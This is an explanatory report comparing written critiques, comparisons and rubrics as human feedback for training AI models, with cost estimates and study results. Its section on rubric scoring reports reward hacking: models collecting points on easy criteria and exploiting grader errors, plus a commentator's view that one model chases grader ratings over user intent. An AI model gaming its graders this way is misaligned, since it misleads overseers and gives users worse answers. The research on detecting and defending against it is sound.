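A critique can carry far more than one bit, but most of its words may add no information. The HelpSteer3 critiques that Wang and colleagues collected at NVIDIA open with a verdict in which only one word can vary. That word has five possible values, so the verdict carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, and less if annotators use some values more often than others.

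Naming the type of fault doesn't help much either. In the Reddit experiment, 77% of the feedback concerned coverage, 16% accuracy, 5% coherence and 2% something else. The category carries only about one bit, since guessing "coverage" would usually be right. The useful part of the feedback is which fact the summary left out. If a post contained 16 facts and each was equally likely to be the important omission, naming the right one would supply four bits, whether the annotator used three words or a paragraph. That is about as much as 13 comparisons at 0.30 bits each.

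Surprising words can also be useless. An annotator's story about a disastrous chickpea curry would be hard to predict, and so would contain many bits of information, but a model would learn nothing about cooking times from it. Nor is a bit about one missing fact interchangeable with a bit about which of two whole answers is better. Counting bits therefore estimates how much a critique could teach, and measuring how much a model learns from it requires training the model.

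### The break-even ratio

The break-even ratio is the number of comparisons that one critique must be worth in training to justify its cost:

break-even ratio = cost of one critique / cost of one comparison.

At the earlier illustrative prices of $2.53 for a specialist's critique and $0.34 for a generalist's comparison, a critique costs about 7.4 times as much as a comparison. The ratio rises to about 22 if three specialists each write a critique and the laboratory keeps only one, while each comparison is made once. It returns to 7.4 if three people also make each comparison. When the same person does both jobs once, as in the Reddit experiment, the ratio is 3.0.

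At 0.30 bits each, 7.4 comparisons carry 2.2 bits, roughly the information an annotator gives by identifying one of five equally likely faults. Twenty-two comparisons carry 6.6 bits, roughly the information given by identifying one of 100 equally likely faults. A specific critique could easily provide the first amount and sometimes the second.

If comparisons were chosen better, a critique would have to improve the model more to justify its cost. If the sevenfold saving in the simulation carried over to real annotators, a critique that cost as much as 7.4 comparisons would have to improve the model as much as about 52 randomly chosen ones.

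A laboratory would measure what a critique is worth by training on increasing amounts of critiques and of comparisons, and seeing how much of each it needs for the same improvement. The answer will change as training goes on, because comparisons have diminishing returns. Scheurer and colleagues' reward model predicted people's choices 53% of the time with 100 comparisons, 67% with 1,000 and 73% with 5,000. A critique is therefore likely to be worth more comparisons to a laboratory that already has many.

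### Written feedback and comparisons on the same posts

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues trained models on written feedback and on comparisons. For the written feedback, a language model wrote five revisions of each summary based on the annotator's remark. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revision that seemed to follow the remark best. For the comparisons, they trained a reward model, generated 64 summaries of each new post and kept the highest-scoring one. The combined method generated 64 summaries with the fine-tuned model and used the reward model to select one. People then ranked the results alongside human-written summaries.

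| Feedback on 5,000 posts | Win rate against human summaries | Annotation time |
|---|---|---|
| Written feedback | 36.0% | 253 hours |
| Comparisons | 45.1% | 85 hours |
| Both | 50.8% | 339 hours |

Using comparisons and written feedback together worked best, so the model learned something from the written feedback that it had not learned from the comparisons. But comparisons alone worked better than written feedback alone and took a third of the time, calculated from the average time for each task.

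That contest was uneven in two ways. The comparison method had to generate 64 summaries for every one it used, so each answer took more compute to produce. It also drew them from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. OpenAI did not let customers fine-tune that model, so the written feedback was used to fine-tune a more basic one.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the extra writing was worth the time. Annotators could have made nearly 15,000 more comparisons in the 253 hours they spent on written feedback. The reward model was still improving at 5,000 comparisons, and nobody tested whether 20,000 would have matched the combined result.

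Much of the benefit of revision came without the annotators' help. When the researchers asked the model to improve a summary, people preferred the new version 59.4% of the time. With the annotator's feedback, that rose to 63.9%. Feedback helped more with the most important fault, which the model fixed in 49.6% of cases with feedback and 30.8% without. At three minutes per piece of feedback, annotators spent about 16 minutes writing for each additional fault the model fixed.

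### Detailed feedback for 9% more time

The highlighting experiment by CH-Wang and colleagues comes much closer to an equal budget, with a break-even ratio of 1.09. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on feedback about 277 answers. People judged the results on 40 new requests, and an AI judge compared answers to 138 such requests.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo from people | Points behind the best model (95% interval) | Elo from AI judge |
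|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 | 71 to 305 | 1355 |
| Plain comparisons | 277 | 1465 | 4 to 247 | 1376 |
| Revision of the first disliked passage | 277 | 1525 | −52 to 183 | 1435 |
| Revision of every disliked passage at once | 277 | 1612 | −52 to 155 | 1617 |
| Step-by-step revisions, sampled | 277 | 1620 | −105 to 120 | 1602 |
| Step-by-step revisions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | Best model | 1629 |

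On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 169 points means the best model would beat the one trained on comparisons about 73% of the time. The interval for that gap corresponds to win rates from close to 50% to 81%. The AI judge made many more comparisons and gave a narrower interval of 207 to 291 points, but its preferences may differ from people's.

With 9% more time, annotators could have made only about 25 extra comparisons, which would hardly have closed the gap. This estimate relies on a baseline of 419 seconds per comparison, which may be too high. If a comparison normally took half as long, a fair test would be against a model trained on about 600 comparisons, and the researchers did not run that test.

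The table also suggests that annotators shouldn't stop at the first fault. Revising only the first disliked passage brought 36% of the gain over comparisons according to human judges and 23% according to the AI judge, though the human figures are too uncertain to be conclusive.

It is unclear whether the extra detail in a full written critique would lead to better revisions than highlights and tick boxes did. CH-Wang and colleagues also say it is unknown whether their method would improve the most advanced models.

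### Human critiques as an answer key

Critiques can also improve the reward model itself. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that critique two answers before choosing one. Developers usually train such a model by checking whether its choice matches people's. With only two options, the model can choose correctly for bad reasons. The researchers found that even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model did so in 44%. This hardly ever happened on mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely.

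Their method uses the human critiques in HelpSteer3 to check the model's reasons:

1. The reward model reads a request and two answers, writes a critique and chooses an answer.
2. A second language model extracts the main points from this critique and from the human one, leaving out minor complaints.
3. It measures the overlap with an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's points that the human made and the share of the human's points that the model made.
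4. The reward model earns nothing for a wrong choice and 1 for a correct one. It earns a bonus if the choice is correct and the F1 score is above 0.5.
5. For pairs without a human critique, another model predicts the bonus. It keeps learning from the pairs that do have one.

Suppose a human critic of the chickpea answer says that the cooking time is too short and the user should soak the chickpeas. A model that makes both points and adds a complaint about seasoning has an F1 score of 0.8 and earns the bonus. One that mentions the cooking time, the seasoning and the answer's brevity scores 0.4 and earns no bonus. An early version counted only how many of the human's points the model covered, and the model learned to produce long lists of complaints. The F1 score therefore also penalises superfluous points.

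The human critiques seem to contain something the checking model could not work out alone. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether a critique was sound 49% of the time without help, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique with the main points of the human ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73% to 92%. Newer models would probably do better unaided, which would shrink the advantage.

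The full training set had 164,062 pairs, 36,255 of them with human critiques. Adding the bonus raised the 7-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy on seven tests from 61.6% to 63.4%. The published averages suggest a larger gain because the higher one leaves out the seventh test. The gain was larger in the chatbot trained with the improved reward model, which won 52% of contests against one trained without critiques and lost 39%, averaged over four AI judges. Its lead ranged from about 5 to 23 percentage points, depending on the judge.

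These gains came from adding critiques to comparisons, so they don't show that critiques are a better use of money than more comparisons. Even one critique for each of the 36,255 pairs would cost about $92,000 at $2.53 each. At $0.34 each, the same money would buy around 270,000 comparisons, more than the entire training set. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba did not test the effect of adding that many comparisons.

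Mixing pairs that have critiques with pairs that don't can also make the reward model worse. When the researchers gave half the pairs a critique bonus and the other half none, the model did worse than with no critiques at all. When they predicted the missing bonuses, it did about as well as with human critiques for every pair.

### Training directly on text

Newer methods use the text itself to train the model. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to improve a model's first answers, since most users won't supply a critique. In the first, the model answers, receives a critique and tries again. Training then makes it more likely to give the improved answer to the original request, without seeing the critique. In the second, the model also learns to predict the critique of its own answer.

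| Test | Trained on scores alone | Trained on improved answers | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 37% | 80% | 88% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH500) | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Story writing (out of 10) | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

When the researchers replaced the critiques with a sentence that only marked the answer correct or incorrect, the first method worked less well, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was an AI model with 235 billion parameters, and the learner had 8 billion, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger model's knowledge. A human critic could provide the same benefit only by knowing more about the task than the learner.

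In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the model doesn't write a second answer after receiving feedback, but recomputes the probability of each token in its first answer with the feedback in view. In one example, the model had written a program to list the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The model then gave a much lower probability to the part of the program that set the upper limit. Training lowered the probability of those tokens and left most of the others alone, whereas a score rewards or penalises the whole program.

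On a test of competitive programming, this method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for the older method of training on scores. It matched the older method's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests, which software produces at almost no cost.

If people had to write the feedback, each commented attempt would be worth about four scored ones. That would exceed a break-even ratio of 3.0 but not one of 7.4. This estimate is rough because it assumes that human comments would be as useful as error messages and that a score costs as much as a comparison. The method also beat training on scores, by 70.2% to 66.6%, on science and tool-use tasks where it had no written feedback and used the model's own successful attempts instead. Part of its advantage therefore comes from making better use of existing data.

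### Why pointing to a mistake speeds up learning

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical explanation of how a short critique could replace a huge number of scores. They consider a problem whose solution has L steps, with n possible choices at each. They measure difficulty by the longest series of attempts in which each one could still surprise a learner who remembered all earlier feedback. The last column of the table gives an example with ten choices at each of five steps.

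| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows with | n = 10, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is correct | nᴸ | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | n × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The complete solution | Constant | 1 |

A learner told only "wrong" may have to try every combination. One who knows where the first mistake is can keep the earlier steps and try the alternatives for that step. A learner given a correction doesn't need to try those alternatives. The numbers in the last column show relative scale and do not predict how many examples a language model would need. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a method that trains on critiques and numerical scores together, uses the same theory to argue for an exponential reduction in the number of examples.

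The exponential gap probably doesn't apply to comparisons, because the "wrong" in this example gives no credit for partial success. If annotators prefer whichever attempt gets further before its first mistake, a learner could try the ten choices for the first step, keep the winner and do the same for each later step, using on the order of n × L comparisons in total. A correction would still be about ten times as efficient in this example, which is above a break-even ratio of 7.4 but below one of 22.

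The theory also requires that the learner understand the feedback well enough to rule out solutions that conflict with it, and that the feedback not be systematically misleading. A learner gains nothing from random text, even if it is long.

Song and colleagues add a reason why critiques help most on tasks that a model usually fails. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, training on scores takes about 1,000 attempts to produce one success it can learn from. A critique can give it useful information about every failure. The model in their experiment solved only 6% of the logic puzzles before training, compared with 38% of the mathematics problems, and critiques helped far more on the puzzles.

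### Why comparisons may still be the better buy

Almost none of these experiments gave each method the same budget, which is the main weakness in the case for critiques. Scheurer and colleagues instead kept the number of posts the same, Song and colleagues the kind of training, and the Alibaba team the set of comparisons, with and without critiques. At the illustrative prices, $10,000 buys about 29,000 comparisons or 3,900 critiques, and a fair test would compare the results of each, ideally along with a mixture bought for the same amount. The comparisons would also have to be well chosen, since a method that beats random pairs may not beat good ones.

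Comparisons may be enough where quality is a matter of taste. A wrong cooking time in a recipe is wrong for everyone, but one reader may dislike a story for the same sentimentality that another enjoys. Thousands of clicks from different people show what most readers prefer, without anyone having to explain why.

Some evidence supports this view. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, human critiques raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 percentage points on the three tests of writing and 2.4 points on the other four. The smallest gain, 0.4 points, was on LitBench, which uses readers' votes on creative writing. However, the critiques came from HelpSteer3, which covers general requests, so critiques of fiction might have helped more. Ye and Benton's results also support the view, since their tenfold saving on research plans would exceed a ratio of 7.4 but their threefold saving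 on short stories would not.

The large gain in story writing that Song and colleagues report is weaker evidence against it, because AI models both wrote the critiques and judged the stories. The trained model may have learned what AI judges rate highly.

Finally, a model must be able to use the critique. Scheurer and colleagues tested this in 2023 by asking models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence and change nothing else. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5% of the time, while a version with 6.7 billion succeeded 8.2% of the time. Hübotter and colleagues likewise found that their method's advantage over scores grew with model size.

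This is less of an obstacle now that Song and colleagues have successfully trained an 8-billion-parameter model on critiques. But more capable models also find more of their own mistakes. Even in 2023, a model fixed the most important fault in nearly a third of summaries without being told what it was. A laboratory gains nothing by paying a person to point out faults that the model can fix unaided, so as models improve, a critique has to contain something the model could not have found by checking its own answer.

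## How can one hour of expert writing cover more AI output?

An hour of expert writing covers more AI output if a model applies the expert's criteria to many answers, an AI critic helps look for faults, or the expert reviews only the items that most need a person. Reusing criteria probably saves the most effort. A legal rubric can save as much effort as it took to write after roughly 12 to 20 answers to the same request. The savings are less certain than they look because models in training learn to score higher without giving better answers, and people may approve an AI's suggestions without checking them.

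### Writing the criteria once

Since a rubric belongs to a request rather than to a single answer, an AI grader can apply the expert's weighted criteria to every answer a model gives. In the simplest version,

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

An expert can write the rubric for a request before the model produces any answers. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, build one rubric per request and reuse it for every answer the model produces in training and in later training runs. A model writes their rubrics, but an expert's rubric would work the same way.

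Expert-written sets of criteria can be very large. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a medical test for AI, or about ten per conversation.

The labour is easier to estimate for a newer set of criteria, *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which is used to grade long research reports by AI systems. One expert drafted a request and its criteria, a second gave feedback until both were satisfied, and a third did a final review. The experts had strong technical backgrounds but weren't necessarily specialists in the subject. They produced 2,593 criteria for 101 requests in more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per request and 65 minutes per criterion. Those hours cover the whole project, including inventing the requests, so the criteria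 alone took less time.

Rubrics are easier to check than critiques, because a second expert can accept or reject each criterion separately. In *PRBench* (2025), a rubric set for legal and financial work, an independent expert reviewed the criteria this way at the end, and the experts agreed on 93.9% of them. That agreement shows that the listed criteria were reasonable, but it is weak evidence that none were missing.

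### When does a rubric pay for itself?

A rubric saves money once it has replaced enough human grading:

break-even number of answers = cost of the rubric / (cost of human grading per answer − cost of AI grading per answer).

*LexRubric* (2026), a test of legal tasks, paid three legal experts $44.10 to $73.50 each per request, or $132 to $221 in total, for a rubric and a reference answer. Lawyers in JudgmentBench took a median of 4.73 minutes to score one document, which costs $11.12 at $141 an hour. If an AI grader using the rubric costs five cents per answer, the rubric breaks even with human grading after 12 answers at the lower price and 20 at the higher one.

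This estimate combines data from two projects, and the experts behind LexRubric may have earned much less than $141 an hour. A team that paid more for the same rubric would break even later. If an expert needs an hour to grade a research report, a 28-hour rubric would break even after 28 reports.

Training can easily produce 80 answers to one legal request if a model writes 16 on each of five passes through the data. Lawyers would charge $890 to score them all. The rubric and the AI grader would cost $136 to $225, so each dollar would cover four to six and a half times as many answers.

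In testing, by contrast, each system may answer a request only once. Sharma and colleagues graded three systems, so they spent more than nine hours of labour per graded answer. Their test set makes economic sense only if other researchers use it too.

Human grading of every answer is also a weak baseline. Clicks can cover just as much output when they are used to train a reward model, which also scores answers to new requests. One rubric in LexRubric costs as much as 29 to 49 comparisons by lawyers, at the $4.51 per comparison calculated earlier. A laboratory would have to train one model on each to find out which is the better purchase.

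### Can a model write the rubric instead?

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a laboratory could do without the expert. They took 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets and asked AI judges to pick the one people preferred. They tested each judge with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with one written by people. For each request, two annotators each wrote a rubric without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two.

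| AI judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human-written rubrics beat the judges' self-written ones by 22 to 28 percentage points across all seven judges. More computation didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four self-written rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

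Many model-written criteria missed a requirement that the user had implied but not stated. One user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, and so favoured an answer that had made up a rate of 3%. The difference between human and model rubrics was greatest for safety, where the right response may be a refusal. One rubric-based method using Gemini 3 Flash was 25.3% accurate on safety with the model's own rubrics and 91.3% accurate with the human ones.

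The gap would be smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. All seven judges had also come out by early 2026, and newer models may notice more unstated requirements.

The judges needed few human criteria, which is the most useful result for someone paying experts by the hour. With only two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, closing 64% of the gap between its score with its own rubric and its score with the full human one. If a lawyer paid $141 an hour can write two essential criteria in ten minutes, the criteria would cost $23.50 and pay for themselves by the third answer.

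A poor rubric can make an AI judge less accurate than having no rubric. In *C2* (2026), a judge based on the open model Qwen3 chose the right answer 61.1% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. This probably exaggerates the difference between good and poor rubrics, because GPT-5 sorted them partly by how well they separated the right answer from the wrong one.

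Even a small change in wording can affect how closely AI graders agree with people. When Sharma and colleagues had a model rewrite the experts' criteria at greater length, agreement fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, where 1 is perfect. Adding a few short examples to each criterion had raised it by 0.01 to 0.03.

Still, model-written rubrics can be good enough to train on. Weng and colleagues combined them with an overall score from an AI judge and software checks on features such as length. Training on this mixture raised the average scores of four models on five tests by 4.7 to 8.7 points. Rubrics for their 13,000 requests would have cost $1.7 million to $2.9 million at LexRubric's prices. A laboratory could reasonably let models write most rubrics and keep its experts for requests with unstated requirements or serious consequences.

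Another compromise is to have experts correct a model's draft. *Xpertbench* (2026) did this for rubrics that mostly had 15 to 40 criteria. Experts can still spend a lot of time on revision. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of AI systems that edit PowerPoint files, six experts spent about 150 hours revising model-drafted rubrics. Sharma and colleagues didn't use model drafts because reviewers may anchor on them.

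### Collecting points without doing the job well

Developers who train a model on rubric scores reward it for whatever the grader accepts. This can go wrong even if the criteria and the grader are correct. Suppose the chickpea rubric gives four points for an hour of simmering, two for soaking, two for confirming the quantity, one for draining and one for advising the user to taste a chickpea. An answer that gets everything right except the cooking time leaves the chickpeas hard, yet it scores 6 out of 10, the same as an answer that produces a good meal with only the soaking and simmering instructions.

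*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this kind of compensation as a way for models to gain reward by meeting easy criteria instead of critical ones. One alternative is to award points for a group of criteria only when all of them are met. If soaking and simmering earned 6 points together and none separately, the answer with the wrong cooking time would score 4.

Graders also make mistakes, and models learn to exploit them during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific requests. They used GPT-4o-mini as a cheap grader in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

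| Training grader | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The damage also appeared on HealthBench, where the medical model trained with the cheap grader improved for 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the better grader was still improving when training ended.

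The graders wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer never stated, or accepted a statement that was merely on the right topic. An expert can reduce the first problem by putting a single requirement in each criterion. The other two require a better grader, which costs more to run. In the legal example, using a grader that costs $1 per answer instead of five cents would raise the break-even point only slightly, from 12–20 answers to 13–22, but would add $76 to the cost of grading 80 answers.

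A better grader can't make up for a missing criterion. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content. All of the criteria in their data had positive weights, so adding false or irrelevant material didn't lower an answer's score. The judges were AI models, so it is uncertain how strongly human experts would have preferred the original.

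Researchers have proposed several defences:

- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't keep optimising for the same list.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training.
- *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training, based on comparisons between answers.
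- Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop. They measure how much more likely the model's answers become when it can see the rubric. Once that difference stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped learning what the rubric was meant to teach.

In all four training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, their signal peaked within 100 steps of the highest score from the three stronger models. The grader's own score kept rising almost to the end, so it did not indicate when the stronger models' score had peaked.

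Because of these problems, a rubric may need maintenance, so its cost isn't entirely fixed. If experts revise a legal rubric three times during training, at a third of the original price each time, the cost doubles and the break-even point rises to 24–40 answers, still well below the 80 in the example.

The newest commercial models may have learned similar habits. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression and doesn't show that rubrics are the cause.

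### Working with an AI critic

An AI critic does some of the searching for errors, while a person remains responsible for each judgement. In a 2024 test of CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues gave some contractors a review form already containing the model's comments on the code. The contractors could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own.

People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, who missed many bugs. These teams also invented fewer faults and made fewer trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, though more than unaided people. The teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, so the people contributed mainly by removing bad comments.

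The way contractors used the form fits that explanation. They kept comments unchanged or deleted them more often than they rewrote them or added new ones. With an AI critic, writing a critique therefore became largely a matter of choosing which comments to keep, which is much closer to clicking.

McAleese and colleagues assumed that more complete critiques would lead to better models, because testing this would have been too expensive. They also point out that a critic could introduce its own errors, which would not average out if many contractors accepted them.

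Newer models are far better at code than CriticGPT. They are much less reliable on questions that nobody can settle by running a test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to judge research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. On the final test of 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

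With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. Fable 5 was narrowly better than chance, and the others were within two standard deviations of chance. The human figure is also an estimate, because for many pairs no independent researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one had, agreement was 83%.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it. An AI critic that did the same would draw a reviewer's attention away from whether the research was worth doing.

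Getting reliable human judgements took a lot of work too. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement was only 53% before the discussion. Afterwards, it was 68% among judgements in which the researchers had strong confidence, and 77% when Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale.

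Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal. An AI critic could plausibly help correct misreadings even if it couldn't choose the better proposal. TASTE tests only whether a model can make that choice, not how useful its comments would be to a researcher.

### Does help save time or improve quality?

McAleese and colleagues found better critiques but didn't report whether the teams worked faster. *AnnoABSA* (Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, measured speed instead. Eight experienced annotators marked opinions in restaurant reviews. In "The pizza was delicious", for example, they would record the pizza, the category "food quality", the word "delicious" and a positive sentiment. Each person labelled 50 reviews with AI suggestions and 50 without, on separate days and in varying order.

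Suggestions cut the average time per review by 30.5%, from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds, so an hour of work would cover 149 reviews instead of 103. Hellwig and colleagues cite savings of 36% to 73% on other tasks, such as finding propaganda in tweets. But they didn't measure whether the labels were as accurate, so some of the speed could have come from annotators accepting suggestions they should have corrected.

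To get this saving without losing accuracy, annotators must catch enough of the AI's errors. Suppose an annotator working alone gets 10% of items wrong and the AI's suggestions are wrong 20% of the time. If the annotator never spoils a correct suggestion, they must fix half of the wrong ones to keep the error rate at 10%. If they fix only a quarter, it rises to 15%.

AI-written critiques save a smaller share of an expert's time on long documents if the expert reads and judges as carefully as before. Suppose an expert spends an hour comparing two reports and 12.5 minutes typing a 500-word critique. Reading an AI critique of the same length instead of writing one would save about ten minutes, or 14% of the total. To save more, the expert would have to spend less time reading or judging the reports. That may be harmless if the AI has found the right passages, but it also makes the expert more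 likely to miss what the AI overlooked.

The evidence on whether people approve whatever they see is incomplete. Contractors deleted many of CriticGPT's comments, so they were not accepting everything. But they missed some invented bugs, and teams of contractors and CriticGPT reported more of these than people working alone. As noted earlier, reviewers marked down 24% of supposedly flawless answers after reading CriticGPT's objections. This is also hard to interpret, because the reviewers may have recognised real faults, or CriticGPT may have persuaded some of them.

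A laboratory could test how carefully its annotators check AI suggestions by planting false ones and counting how many they accept. It could also remove some correct comments and check whether anyone adds them back, to see whether annotators overlook what the AI doesn't mention. The test would need to run for several hours, since a person who checks carefully in the first hour may not do so in the fourth.

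### Sending people only some of the items

Routing means deciding which items go to people and which go to a model. The research institute Ai2 developed a method for comparisons, which Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes. It works as follows:

1. Researchers collect human and GPT-4 judgements on the same pairs of answers. Ai2's set, MultiPref, has more than 10,000.
2. They train reward models on different mixtures of human and AI judgements and test each one on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.
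3. A statistical model learns to predict the test score from the kinds of items that people judged, such as those with long requests or very similar answers.
4. The researchers simulate many new mixtures and choose the one with the best predicted score.

On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human judgements beat the version judged entirely by people. At that ratio, an hour of human work would cover 2.7 times as many pairs. Miranda reports a similar pattern on other datasets.

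Human judgements helped most on requests that raised moderate safety concerns or had a moderate number of requirements. This may be because GPT-4 could handle the simple requests, while the most complex ones were as hard for people as for the model. Ai2 used crowdworkers, though, and specialists might have helped more on complex requests.

Routing saves human work only on later datasets, because Ai2 needed both kinds of judgement for the original one. The pairs that go to people may also take longer than average. If they took 50% longer, an hour would cover 1.8 times as many pairs instead of 2.7. The researchers chose the mixtures for their predicted scores on RewardBench and then measured success on RewardBench, so the improvement may be smaller on other tests. The right mixture also changes as models improve. The 37% applies to GPT-4 in 2024, and a laboratory using a newer model would have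 to estimate it again.

AI critics can also help with routing. McAleese and colleagues had a reward model score CriticGPT's critiques, then sent people the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first. This increased the chance of finding a real problem and reduced the number of invented ones. The same approach could direct an expert to answers where writing a critique is likely to be worth the time.

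If an AI chooses which answers people review, they may never see the mistakes it is confident about. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers contain a serious fault, and an AI flags 500 answers that include 70 of them. Reviewing only the flagged answers saves 95% of the work but misses the other 30. A random check of 200 of the remaining 9,500 answers has only a 47% chance of finding even one. To have a 95% chance, people would have to check about 900, which would bring the total to 1,400 answers and reduce the saving to 86%.

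## Who can supervise AI systems when feedback is written?

When an hour of one expert's written feedback applies to thousands of answers, fewer people supervise the system, so it matters more who they are. Written feedback favours people who are well educated, know some English and are used to explaining themselves. It also lets a small group state an objection that a majority vote would hide, provided developers keep it when they combine everyone's feedback. Ordinary users are the largest potential source of feedback, because many already correct chatbots in conversation, probably without thinking of it as supervision.

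### General crowd workers

Crowd workers who give feedback by clicking don't have to write. Surveys give some idea of who drops out when people do have to write. Across 30 open questions put to US adults, Pew Research Center found that women, younger adults, Black and Hispanic adults, and people with less formal education skipped more often than men, older adults, White adults and people with more education. Adults who leaned towards neither main party had a median skip rate of 31%, compared with 13% for supporters of each party. Among those who answered, people with a postgraduate degree wrote an average of 107 characters, compared with 74 for people with no more than a high school diploma.

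Difficulty with writing may not be the main reason people skip questions. The education gap in skipping was about the same for questions that needed one word and questions that needed several sentences. People who skip both kinds may not care about the subject, and pay could overcome a lack of interest more easily than a lack of skill.

However, pay didn't solve the problem in a large project at Meta. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset called Community Alignment. To create it, 3,603 people in five countries repeatedly chose the best of four answers. They made 233,319 choices and explained 44% of them, or about 103,000. They earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The researchers wanted the annotators to resemble each country's users of generative AI, and education was the hardest characteristic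 to match.

| Country | Secondary school or less | At least some graduate study |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 17% | 22% |
| France | 7% | 50% |
| India | 15% | 29% |
| Italy | 16% | 45% |
| United States | 8% | 42% |

Age was a problem too, since annotators over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software.

The same team also surveyed 15,000 people in these countries, who only clicked on the answer they preferred. That sample did match each country's population on education. The contrast suggests that more people can take part when they only have to click, but differences in recruitment may also explain it. The polling company YouGov recruited the survey participants, while the explanations came through a data vendor, and crowd workers tend to be well educated whatever the task.

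Training may matter as much as schooling. Community Alignment's annotators first completed ten practice conversations and justified every choice. Each group of 500 could move on only when auditors rated at least 85% of its sampled explanations as medium or high quality. Few crowd workers seem to get that much preparation. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of US data workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Poor critiques from crowd workers are therefore weak evidence that they couldn't write good ones with better training.

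A model trained without these people may serve confused readers badly. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, studied WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In a sample of 5,000 users, 60% preferred expert-level answers, but 24% wanted answers a beginner could easily understand. If graduates write most of the critiques, few people will complain that an answer is too hard to follow.

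### Credentialed specialists

Lawyers, doctors and engineers explain their judgements at work, so giving written feedback is mostly familiar to them. Specialists also supplied a large share of HelpSteer3, since 35% of the critiques that Wang and colleagues collected concerned science or code.

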